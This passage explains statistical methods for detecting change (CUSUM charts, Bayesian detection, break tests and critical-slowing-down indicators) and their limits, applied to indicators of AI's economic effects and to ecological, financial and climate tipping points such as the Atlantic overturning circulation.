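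$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + z_n - k)$$

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds the average. The allowance *k* pulls the total back down in normal times, and the total never goes below zero. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit, *h*. As Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, the best allowance is half the size of the shift that the monitor wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, that is 0.5.

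In this invented example, the average share of missed errors rises to about 25 percent from month 3:

| Month | Errors missed (%) | *z* | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 23 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 28 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 22 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 27 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 25 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 21 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 29 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
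| 11 | 26 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 28 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

No single month stands out, but the total passes a limit of 5 in month 12, the tenth month of the higher rate. With a limit of 4, the alarm would have come in month 10. The total was last at zero in month 2, so the best estimate is that the change began in month 3.

The example is close to the average case. SAS, a statistical software company, publishes tables of how long such charts take to sound an alarm. The figures below are for a pair of charts, one for rises and one for falls, with an allowance of 0.5 and independent observations.

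| Data | Delay, limit 5 | Delay, limit 4 | Between false alarms, limit 5 | Between false alarms, limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 10.4 | 8.4 | 465 | 168 |
| Monthly | 10 months | 8 months | 39 years | 14 years |
| Quarterly | 2.6 years | 2.1 years | 116 years | 42 years |
| Annual | 10 years | 8 years | 465 years | 168 years |

Lowering the limit to 4 detects the shift two observations sooner but makes false alarms nearly three times as frequent. With monthly data, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first ten years rises from about 23 to 51 percent. With annual data, a much lower limit is acceptable, because a limit of 4 gives a false alarm only about once every 168 years. But even a limit of 2, which gives one about every 19 years, takes more than four years to detect the shift. Collecting data more often helps far more than adjusting the limit, provided that the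 monthly figures are not much noisier than the annual ones.

Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. With a limit of 5, detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes 38 observations on average, or more than three years of monthly data. An allowance of 0.25 and a limit of 8 would reduce the average to 29 observations, with a false alarm every 368 observations.

All these averages assume that the monitor knows the normal mean and standard deviation exactly. With only ten past observations, the estimated mean has a standard error of about 0.3 standard deviations. If the estimate is wrong by 0.25 standard deviations, the average time between false alarms falls from 465 observations to 139. A new indicator with a short history can therefore produce false alarms more often than these averages suggest.

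Bayesian online detection produces a probability of change instead of an alarm. After each reading, it updates the probability of each possible date for the last change, based on how well that date would have predicted the reading and on an assumed frequency of changes. If monitors assume a 1 percent chance of a change each month, a reading that is ten times as likely after a change as before one raises the probability of a change to about 9 percent, and a second such reading raises it to about 50 percent. With an assumed monthly chance of 0.1 percent, two such readings would raise it only to about 9 percent. There are no past cases of structural disempowerment from which to estimate this frequency, so monitors who use this method should publish results for several assumed frequencies.

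### Problems with social data

Unemployment this month usually resembles unemployment last month. This *autocorrelation*, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, makes high readings come in runs that look like a lasting change. Bourazas gives the example of a chart designed to go 200 observations between false alarms, which would go only 38 if each reading had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. The usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones and run the chart on the model's errors.

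A model that predicts each value from earlier ones soon starts to predict part of any shift in the data, so its errors understate the shift. With a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive months, detecting a shift of one standard deviation would take more than two years of monthly data rather than ten months. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) instead resamples blocks of past data with their autocorrelation intact and adjusts the alarm limit until false alarms are as rare as intended. This requires a long record from a period without changes, which few AI indicators have.

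Because estimates may later be revised, monitors should compare first estimates with past first estimates. When a statistical office revises a whole series, monitors should recalculate the chart from the beginning and publish both the old and new charts.

Changes to survey questions can cause even bigger jumps. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), measured adoption rose from about 10 to 17 percent without any surge in actual use. A CUSUM on this series would have produced a false alarm. Monitors should end the chart when the question changes and start a new one with its own baseline.

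Once a series is finished, researchers can check whether their result holds when they exclude the period in which the measurement changed. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), one negative estimate for 2021 to 2025 disappeared when the researchers excluded 2021, the year the Labour Force Survey was redesigned.

A CUSUM works best for sudden jumps and is slow to detect a gradual slope. If the share of missed errors rose by a tenth of a standard deviation each month, the total would stay at zero for five months and pass the limit of 5 only in month 15 (ignoring noise). By then the share would be 1.5 standard deviations above normal. Break tests that fit constant levels also handle slopes badly, since they divide a steady rise into steps and give each step a date. Fitting trend lines avoids this. *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* (Poleg)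 fitted two connected lines to the Census Bureau's figures under the old wording. Adoption rose by 1.2 percentage points a year until about August 2024 and by 4.4 after that. Poleg calls the date exploratory because it came from a search through the data.

The pandemic distorted the average and spread of many series. In the data that Frank and colleagues used, the monthly risk that computer and mathematical workers would claim unemployment benefits averaged 6.4 percent in 2020 and 2021, compared with 3.8 percent in the five years before and 2.4 percent in 2022. If monitors include 2020 when they calculate the standard deviation, it will be so large that the chart barely reacts to later changes. They can estimate normal variation from calmer years, treat the pandemic as a temporary break with known dates, and restart the chart afterwards.

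A series can also become more volatile without its average changing. If the standard deviation doubles, a one-sided chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations will give one after about 15. A separate CUSUM for the variance helps identify this change. For tests on finished series, Boldea and Hall describe bootstraps that allow the variance to change over time.

Finally, an observer with many indicators will get many false alarms. Fifty independent monthly charts with a limit of 5 would together produce one false alarm about every nine months. To reduce that to one every 39 years, each chart would need a limit of about 8.9, and the average delay would grow from 10 months to 18. A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that this can cause long delays when a change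 comes late, because the alarm threshold rises over time. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) points out that if nothing has changed and the observer stops at the first alarm, every reported change is false. An error rate for continuous monitoring must therefore account for how long the monitoring has lasted. The simplest protection is to choose a few main indicators in advance and use the rest to investigate alarms.

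### Break tests on data since late 2022

A short data series can make it hard to tell whether anything has changed. *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026) tested for a break in the correlation between Irish data centres' electricity use and GDP. The most likely date was early 2021, but with only 39 observations, the test could not rule out that the correlation had not changed.

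Different methods can also disagree about the same data. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applied an algorithm that dated breaks in Canadian unemployment to May 2017 and January 2024, but a stability test based on cumulative sums found no significant break (*p* = 0.667). The algorithm found no break in the spring of 2020, when Canadian unemployment more than doubled, which is a reason to doubt the dates it did find.

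One way to test a suspected break date is to compare it with dates when nothing special happened. For each month of 2022, *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) tested for a break in the relationship between AI innovation and the public's response to it, then ranked the months by how much the break improved the fit. February, which had no major AI event, ranked first, while November, when ChatGPT appeared, ranked eleventh out of twelve. However, a separate measure of how strongly the relationship was shifting peaked around November.

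A failure to find a change is informative only if the test had enough *power*, meaning a good chance of detecting a change if one occurred. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, examined the power of studies that compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. American workers report that AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours. Even if employers had turned all of that saving into job losses, these studies could still have missed the effect.

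Meng and Chen compared 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025 and found no significant link between exposure to AI and employment growth. To rule out the possibility that all the time saved with AI had turned into job losses, their standard error would have to be 51 to 64 percent smaller, which would take roughly four to eight times as much data if the observations were independent. This calculation assumes that workers' use of AI is proportional to their occupation's exposure, which nobody has verified, but it is still a good reason not to be reassured by a finding of no clear effect.

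Frank and colleagues provide the most detailed break analysis of exposed occupations. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure and applied a Bai-Perron method to monthly unemployment risk from January 2015 to October 2025. All five groups had breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022. The three most exposed groups also had a break between April and June 2023, after which their risk levelled off or fell.

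These dates are less precise than they look. The researchers required at least 12 months between breaks, and many of the breaks are exactly 12 months apart, so the rule probably helped determine the dates. The method also fits a constant level between breaks, so it could have shown a gradual rise during 2022 as a step in April.

Even an exact date would not identify the cause. The April 2022 break also appeared in the least exposed group, which includes construction workers, and this suggests an economy-wide cause. The US central bank had started raising interest rates a month earlier. Its main rate had been above 3 percent for only two months when ChatGPT was released, so researchers can barely separate the effects of high interest rates and widely available chatbots in American data. They would learn more from countries where the two did not coincide, such as Japan, whose central bank kept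 its policy rate below zero until March 2024.

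## Testing whether a system recovers more slowly from shocks

A break test or a CUSUM can detect a change only once the data have shifted. That may be too late for a system near a tipping point, because its average may hardly move before it jumps. Some systems take longer and longer to recover from small shocks before they jump, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. If this warning sign were reliable, people watching for structural disempowerment could use it even though they have no record of past collapses and don't know where the tipping point lies.

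The ball that illustrated hysteresis can also illustrate critical slowing down. In a steep valley, the ball rolls back quickly after a nudge. As the valley flattens, the same nudge sends the ball farther and it takes longer to return, until the valley disappears and the ball rolls away. Someone who can't see the valley can still time the ball's return. If wind is always pushing the ball, they don't need to nudge it. A ball that returns slowly stays closer to where it was a moment ago, so its autocorrelation rises. The effects of successive gusts also build up before they fade, so its variance rises.

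Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that these signs should appear in many kinds of system, from fisheries to financial markets, regardless of their details. They simulated a harvested population at a low harvest rate and then close to collapse. The correlation between successive population sizes rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation rose nearly sixfold.

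### The mathematics of a flattening valley

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, use the simplest model of such a tipping point, known as a saddle-node bifurcation:

$$dX_t = -(X_t^2+\lambda)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t$$

*X* is the state of the system, λ stands for outside conditions, and σ is the strength of the random shocks. While λ is negative, the system has a stable state at √|λ|, the bottom of the valley, and an unstable one at −√|λ|, the top of the ridge. As λ rises towards zero, the two states move closer together until they merge at zero and no stable state remains.

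Near the bottom of the valley, a small displacement shrinks at a rate of 2√|λ|. For observations a time Δ apart, this gives

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{4\sqrt{|\lambda|}}, \qquad \text{autocorrelation} = e^{-2\sqrt{|\lambda|}\,\Delta}$$

| λ | Recovery rate | Time to recover halfway | Autocorrelation (Δ = 1) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.25σ² |
| −0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.5σ² |
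| −0.01 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 2.5σ² |

Much of the signal comes late. The variance only doubles between the first two rows, as conditions move three-quarters of the way to the tipping point, and then grows fivefold over most of the remaining quarter.

The system may cross the ridge before then. The distance from the valley floor to the ridge shrinks from 2 to 0.2 across the table. If σ is 0.1, the standard deviation in the last row is about 0.16, so ordinary fluctuations would probably have carried the system over the ridge already. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen note that observers need time to measure the signal before a chance jump takes the system over.

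### How to run the test

The most direct test is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. Scheffer and colleagues considered this safe, since very small disturbances are enough. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions*, is more cautious, because nobody may know beforehand what counts as a small disturbance for a particular system.

Most researchers instead use the fluctuations that occur anyway. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) illustrates methods for doing this with simulated ecological data. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) applied such methods to share prices before crashes in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*. They first subtracted a smooth curve from four years of daily closing values, because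 a long-term trend would itself raise the variance and the autocorrelation. They then calculated both measures over a 500-day window, which they moved forward through the data.

They calculated Kendall's τ over the 250 days before each crash to see whether the measures were rising. This statistic compares every pair of values. It is 1 if the later value is always higher, −1 if it is always lower, and near 0 if there is no consistent direction.

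A high τ is weak evidence by itself, because two successive 500-day windows share 499 days, and their variances can drift upwards together for months even when the system itself is not changing. Researchers therefore need a null model. As in the bootstrap for break tests, they simulate series, but here the series resemble the real one without approaching a tipping point.

The result can also depend on the settings. A short window gives noisy estimates, while a long one blurs the change that the researcher wants to detect. If the smooth curve follows the data too closely, subtracting it removes the slow fluctuations that carry the signal. Lehnertz recommends choosing the settings in advance and keeping them constant. Guttal and colleagues checked their interpretation of the Dow Jones index for 2011 to 2015 with more than 1.25 million combinations of settings.

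The test needs a lot of data. Suppose a monitor compares 50 observations from the first row of the table above with 50 from the second. The autocorrelation should rise from 0.14 to 0.37, but this rise is only about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference, so chance could easily produce it. The monitor would need about 150 observations in each window for the rise to reach twice the standard error, and conditions would have to stay constant within each window.

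When the record is short, researchers can measure many connected units once instead of one unit many times. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) explains why this often fails on irregular networks. The units differ from one another even when the system is far from a tipping point, and those differences mix with the fluctuations. In Masuda's simulations, the same indicator on the same network could rise or fall before the system tipped, depending on what was driving the change. Subtracting each unit's normal value makes the variance across units a better indicator, but it does little for most of the others.

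### Jumps that give no such warning

Recovery slows only if the system is gradually losing stability. Under Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's condition, the random shocks must be much faster than the system's recovery, and the recovery must be much faster than the change in outside conditions. Many abrupt changes happen without this gradual loss of stability.

| Cause of the jump | What happens to the ball | Does recovery slow first? |
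|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of stability | The valley flattens until the ball rolls out | Yes |
| Sudden shock | One hard push sends the ball over the ridge | No |
| Noise | Several small pushes happen to come in the same direction | No |
| Fast change | The valley moves sideways and leaves the ball behind | Not as a rule |

In the last case, the system could have adapted to the same change if it had come more slowly. It may still recover from small shocks as quickly as before, so its recovery speed would give no warning.

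Slowing can also occur when no collapse is coming. Scheffer and colleagues note that it appears before some thresholds where a system changes steeply but without hysteresis, so a positive test does not show that the change ahead would be hard to undo. *Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) describes another source of false signals. When parts of a system influence one another unequally, a small shock can grow for a while before it dies away. Variance and autocorrelation then rise for a time, even though the system is stable and far from any tipping point. This is a serious problem for social data because unequal influence is normal in companies, markets and governments.

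Monitors also have to watch the variable that is losing stability. Suppose they can only measure its sum with an unrelated, stable variable whose variance is always 2.5σ². As λ moves from −1 to −0.25 and then −0.01, the variance of the sum goes from 2.75σ² to 3σ² and then 5σ². In the first step it rises by only 9 percent, although the variance of the critical variable doubles. By the last step, someone who mistook the sum for the critical variable would calculate from the formula that 30 percent of the original distance remained, when only 1 percent did. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that the signal eventually emerges unless the measure contains nothing of the critical variable, but it may emerge too late to use. They conclude that the absence of a signal is not evidence of safety.

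### Why collapses alone make a misleading test

Controlled experiments support the idea well. By 2009, researchers had confirmed critical slowing down in lasers and neurons. Later experiments tested living populations. John Drake and Blaine Griffen gradually reduced the food of laboratory water fleas, Annelies Veraart and colleagues exposed cyanobacteria to increasing light, and Lei Dai and colleagues diluted yeast cultures more and more heavily. All three teams found warning signs before the populations collapsed. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* reports that variance and autocorrelation also rose in an entire lake when ecologists gradually changed its food web by adding predatory fish.

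In an experiment, researchers know what is pushing the system and can compare it with one they left alone. Historical records rarely allow this. Researchers usually choose past cases, such as a climate shift or a ruined lake, because the system collapsed, and then look for a signal in the years before. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how choosing cases this way can make a useless signal look successful.

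The name "prosecutor's fallacy" comes from errors like the one in the California trial *People v. Collins*. A mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit. But several innocent people in a large population might match, so the chance that a matching defendant is innocent can be much higher than that. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Similarly, collapse by chance may be very unlikely in any one system, but someone who searches history for collapses will find the systems in which it happened.

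Boettiger and Hastings simulated 1,000 populations under constant conditions. None was approaching a tipping point, but 266 died out by chance. Many of these showed stronger rises in variance or autocorrelation than the typical population. A stable population can collapse by chance only through a rapid series of losses. During such a series, each population size is close to the one before, which raises the autocorrelation, and the last is far from the usual size, which raises the variance.

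These do not count as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because each was still more likely to recover than to die out when the forecast was made. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any unusually large deviation produces the same rise in variance, even if the system then returns to normal.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted an explicit model of a system approaching a tipping point and found no such approach in any of the 266 cases. They warn that the bias can affect this method too. A fair test of any indicator has to include systems that did not collapse.

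### Lakes, share prices and beehives

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, ran such a test on nine lakes with long plankton records. They first checked which lakes had passed a tipping point by looking for an abrupt shift over time, a matching shift in response to water temperature and nutrients, two distinct states, and signs of hysteresis. Of 18 records, one for plant plankton and one for animal plankton in each lake, only four qualified. Lake Mendota in Wisconsin did not qualify, although earlier research had reported a regime shift there.

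O'Brien and colleagues then compared 44 series that led up to a transition with 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance, even though they had chosen the data preparation that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes that changed. Indicators that combined several species did slightly better, and a machine-learning model did poorly. After preparation, the yearly records typically covered only 17 years up to the transition, so slowing may have occurred without being detectable. Lake managers will rarely have longer records, so they would face the same problem.

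Stock markets offer much more data. Guttal and colleagues studied three American share indexes, one German and one British, and found that variance rose before major crashes but autocorrelation rose little or not at all. In 115 years of daily data for the Dow Jones index, they counted 16 periods in which variance climbed almost without interruption (τ above 0.9). Nine preceded a crisis and seven were false alarms. The lead times ranged from three months to five years, so the alarms were also a poor guide to timing. Nine is a generous count, because it includes a 1983 crisis in Israel, and there is no obvious reason why an American share index would become more variable before that.

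Guttal and colleagues suggest that the shocks grew stronger while the markets' stability stayed the same. In their simulations, increasing the noise raises the variance, leaves the autocorrelation flat and eventually causes a jump. Monitors should therefore track both variance and autocorrelation, because a rise in variance alone may mean stronger shocks rather than a less stable system.

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, found evidence of slowing before the 1987 crash, but mixed or insignificant results for the crises of 1997, 2000 and 2008. Guttal and colleagues had found no strong sign of slowing in 1987, so even the one positive result may depend on the method.

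The test closest to everyday monitoring involved honeybees. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) analysed ten hives in northern Italy. Beekeepers had treated five against a parasitic mite and left the other five infested. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November 2018. Four of the infested colonies collapsed and the other six survived.

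Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator by its AUC, the chance that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen failing colony as more at risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

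Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the failing hives, as the theory predicts, but also in healthy ones. The plain average did best, although ten hives are too few to establish that it works. If each hive counts once, an indicator with no predictive value would score 0.66 or more about one time in five.

Several conditions for the test were not met. Temperature is an indirect measure of a colony's strength, and in some hives it stayed steady while the number of bees fell. The random fluctuations were strongly autocorrelated, which can hide a slowing recovery. The record was also far too short. In simulations of a colony under rising mortality, significant signals appeared only after about 1,600 days of data, and one-year records gave none that lasted.

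The average may have done better because it was the most direct sign of decline. In the models that Proverbio and colleagues studied, a colony shrinks steadily to nothing as more foragers die, with no sudden drop from a healthy state. Arnold and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals to Identify Epidemic*, also found the average among the best indicators in simulations of measles returning as vaccination fell. With perfect diagnosis, the AUC was 0.70 for variance and 0.68 for the average number of cases. But when doctors used an imperfect test during large outbreaks of a similar disease, every indicator's AUC was within 0.05 of chance (0.5). Monitors should therefore check whether a simple average does just as well before they rely on critical slowing down. The same applies in climate research, where scientists have used critical slowing down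 to warn of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation.

Proverbio and colleagues suggest that even a mediocre alert could help beekeepers if it came a month early. They tested average temperature as an alarm, using the threshold that best separated collapsing hives from surviving ones among the same ten hives. With daily data, the alarm sounded for eight hives, only two of which collapsed, and missed the other two that collapsed. With 20-minute readings, it sounded for all ten, so a beekeeper who acted on it would have treated every hive, which they could have done without an alarm.

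## How warnings of climate tipping points have performed

Climate scientists have looked for critical slowing down in the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface of the Atlantic. In the far north the water loses its heat, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. Northern Europe would be much colder without that heat.

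The circulation may have a tipping point because it partly sustains itself. Saltier water is denser and sinks more easily, so the salt the currents carry north helps keep them going. If warming or meltwater weakens the currents, less salt arrives, the surface water becomes less dense, and the currents weaken further. In many climate models, this feedback produces two stable states, one strong and one weak, with hysteresis between them.

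### Short records and their stand-ins

Scientists have measured the whole Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) continuously only since 2004, using moored instruments, a submarine cable and satellites. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, describe the downward trend in this record as weak and only marginally significant. They write that telling a lasting decline from natural variation probably takes 30 to 70 years of continuous measurement. The Florida Current, which is part of the AMOC, has stayed broadly stable since cable measurements began in 1982.

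For a longer record, researchers use sea surface temperatures south of Greenland, which go back to 1870. A weaker circulation brings less heat there, so this patch should warm less than the rest of the ocean. Researchers subtract global warming from the patch's temperature and treat what remains as a sign of the circulation's strength. Other indirect measures give conflicting results. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, notes that a reconstruction from sea levels shows a decline, but reconstructions from water density and from heat exchange with the air show no significant decline.

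Even 150 years of monitoring may be too short. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found that rising variance and autocorrelation could give up to 250 years' warning of a simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

### From a warning sign to a date

In 2021 the climate scientist Niklas Boers found signs that the Atlantic overturning circulation had lost stability, using eight indirect measures based on sea-surface temperature and salinity. Boers concluded that the circulation might have moved close to a tipping point over the past century, but did not estimate when it would collapse.

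In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated when the circulation would collapse. They assumed that it was approaching a saddle-node bifurcation, the simple tipping point described in the previous section, and that conditions had moved towards it at a constant pace since 1924. One of their methods extrapolated the rise in variance and autocorrelation to the point where the circulation would lose stability. The other fitted the whole model directly to the sea-surface record. The University of Copenhagen (2023) announced that the circulation would collapse "with 95 percent certainty" between 2025 and 2095, most likely in 2057. Harmsen writes in *The climate scientist's dilemma* that the two researchers spoke to more than 70 journalists, and that most of the coverage said a collapse could come as early as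 2025.

That year came from a calculation with a coding error. *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2024), a note published with the corrected code, reports that fixing the error moved the second method's estimate by eight years, to 2065, with a range of 2037 to 2109. The first method still gives 2057. The journal published the *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025) in August 2025, and 2025 was the earliest year given in the headlines.

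Their calculations also show that such a signal might be useful only briefly. With their parameter estimates, a 50-year window of data can first reveal a significant rise in variance about 60 years before the tipping point. About 40 years later, the expected wait for a chance collapse falls below 50 years, so the circulation could easily collapse before the window fills with new data.

### Why the date did not hold up

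In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested three methods for predicting when a system will tip. They ran 10,000 simulations of a system that cannot tip, with a downward trend and increasingly persistent random shocks. The Ditlevsens' second method produced a collapse date in every run, extrapolating autocorrelation did so in about three-quarters, and a method designed to allow for changing shocks did so in about half. All three methods also assume that the pressure on the system keeps growing at its past rate. For carbon dioxide, that would happen only in an extreme scenario with rapid growth in fossil fuel use.

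Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, replaced the Ditlevsens' equation with one that allows a tipping point but does not require it. The new equation fitted the same record at least as well and projected a continued gradual weakening, with no collapse. When they applied the Ditlevsens' method to 1,000 artificial records generated with the new equation, the estimated collapse dates still clustered around the middle of this century.

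The result also depends on how much global warming researchers subtract from the sea-surface record. The Ditlevsens subtracted twice the global average, because they expected the region to warm faster than the rest of the ocean. Subtracting it once, as earlier researchers had, moves their estimate to 2123. Morr and colleagues found that the Pacific at similar latitudes had warmed at about the global rate, which supports subtracting it once. They also report that the Ditlevsens left out a step in weighting the data by area and included ice-covered patches of sea. With both corrected, the rise in variance and autocorrelation no longer passes the Ditlevsens' significance test.

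*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) takes a more physical approach, using a climate model to find where warning signals should be clearest and then looking for them in reconstructions of ocean conditions at the southern end of the Atlantic. Its average estimate of the collapse date is 2050, but the estimated probability of a collapse before then is 59 percent with one reconstruction and over 90 percent with two others.

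| Estimate | Central year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, as first published | 2057 | 2025–2095 |
| The same, corrected | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| The same, subtracting global warming once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* | 2050 | 2037–2064 (10–90%) |
| Morr and colleagues, Ditlevsens' model with weaker prior assumptions | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
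| Ben-Yami and colleagues, other data and stand-ins | none given | 2050–8065 |

The last range, reported by TerraDaily, spans 6,000 years even if the tipping model is right. These estimates can't be tested against past cases, because no one has observed a collapse with modern instruments. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, calls this a "zero-shot" prediction problem and argues that it therefore requires very strong theory.

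The objections to the date are convincing, but they do not show that the circulation is safe. Morr and colleagues say they do not dispute that it could collapse or may already have lost stability. Boers, who reported the loss of stability in 2021, co-wrote both critiques.

### Which collapse, and how fast

The circulation may not collapse all at once. Lohmann's 2025 paper models two regions where water sinks, one near Greenland and Labrador and one in the Nordic seas. Depending on how warming and fresh water affect each region, the sinking can stop in one first or in both together. Warning signals from the second region can stay flat even when the whole circulation is about to collapse. Even the strength of the circulation gives only a weak signal until very late. Extrapolation can also date the collapse too early or too late, depending on the variable used.

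Some researchers have looked for physical signs instead. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, proposed tracking how much fresh water the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) carries across the ocean's southern boundary. In their simulation, this transport reached a minimum before the circulation collapsed, and data for the real ocean suggested that it was heading the same way. But two of the three researchers, writing with Börner in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026), have since said that the indicator works only when conditions change slowly and is not useful under rapid warming.

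The same study is evidence against a fixed temperature threshold. In one climate model, the Atlantic circulation survived 5.5°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year. When it rose by 2.5 parts per million a year, close to the present rate of 2.6, the circulation began to collapse at about 2°C. Slow warming gave the deep ocean time to adjust, and more evaporation made the Atlantic saltier. Fast warming made the surface water lighter before the deep ocean could adjust.

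The researchers added a large amount of fresh water to the model's Atlantic to correct for its excessive stability, so the 2°C figure is not a forecast. With less added water, the circulation recovered in an intermediate emissions scenario in which it had otherwise collapsed. The study is stronger evidence that the speed of change matters than it is for the 2°C figure. If speed does matter, an alarm tied only to temperature could come too late. Critical slowing down may also give no warning when change is fast.

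Researchers still disagree about whether climate models make the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) too stable or too fragile. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) compares the loss of stability in observations and models. The two match only if the models warm by more than the Paris Agreement's goal, which suggests that the real circulation could tip earlier than models predict. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks examine whether the models are instead too fragile. When modellers extended their simulations to 2300, the deep circulation shut down in every model under the highest emissions, and in at least one model under every scenario. Yet direct measurements show no clear decline, and some of these models react too strongly to greenhouse gases. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks want researchers to test each step of the simulated collapse,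 though they do not claim that the models are probably too fragile.

In those simulations, the deep winter mixing of the northern seas stops first, within 20 to 30 years, and the deep circulation shuts down over 50 to 100 years. Monitoring the mixing could give Europe decades to prepare for the cold, though the warning might come too late to prevent it. It could also produce false alarms. Mixing in the Labrador Sea weakened and at times stopped between 2021 and 2023, but nobody knows whether that is part of a lasting decline.

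### A false alarm over Arctic sea ice

*Nonlinear Dynamics and Chaos* (2010) lists Arctic sea ice among the greatest tipping threats. Bright ice reflects sunlight and dark water absorbs it, so melting could cause more melting. Valerie Livina and Timothy Lenton found an abrupt change in the ice's fluctuations in 2007 and at first interpreted it as a shift to a new stable state. By 2013 they had dropped that interpretation because it depended on how they removed the seasonal cycle from the data. The fluctuations had not reliably slowed before the change, although the indicators suggested that the summer ice had become less stable since then.

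An abrupt loss did not follow. In 2025 Mark England and colleagues reported that September Arctic sea ice had not declined significantly over the previous two decades, though it remained far below its level in the 1980s. Climate models suggest that lost summer ice can return within a few years if temperatures are low enough, because open water loses heat quickly in winter and thin ice grows fast.

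Till Wagner and Ian Eisenman showed in 2015 that such a signal can appear without a tipping point. They simulated a warming climate in which the ice disappears smoothly, and the autocorrelation of summer ice still rose. Open water takes longer to warm and cool than ice does, so each year resembled the last more closely as the ice disappeared. Variance fell in the same simulation, so checking it too would have helped, but they found that a similar mechanism could raise both variance and autocorrelation. In that case, someone who knew only these statistics could not tell a smooth change from an approaching tipping point.

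### A threshold judged to be crossed

The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, which the University of Exeter coordinated, concludes that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point. It puts the threshold at 1.2°C of global warming (range 1.0 to 1.5°C), and the planet had warmed by about 1.4°C by then.

This judgement rests mainly on visible damage. Corals that overheat expel the algae that feed them, turn white and often die. A global bleaching event that began in 2023 exposed more than 80 percent of the world's reef area to dangerous heat. Severe bleaching used to strike a typical reef every 25 to 30 years. By 2016 the gap had shrunk to about six years, but even fast-growing corals need around a decade to recover. Seaweed can also take over a dead reef and keep young corals from settling.

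Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, accepts that reefs are declining but points to evidence that corals can adapt, and thinks some reefs could remain viable at 2°C. He also worries that people will give up on reefs they believe are lost. A single global threshold summarizes thousands of reefs with different species and temperatures. Since 1.4°C lies within the report's range, reefs have likely, but not certainly, crossed the threshold.

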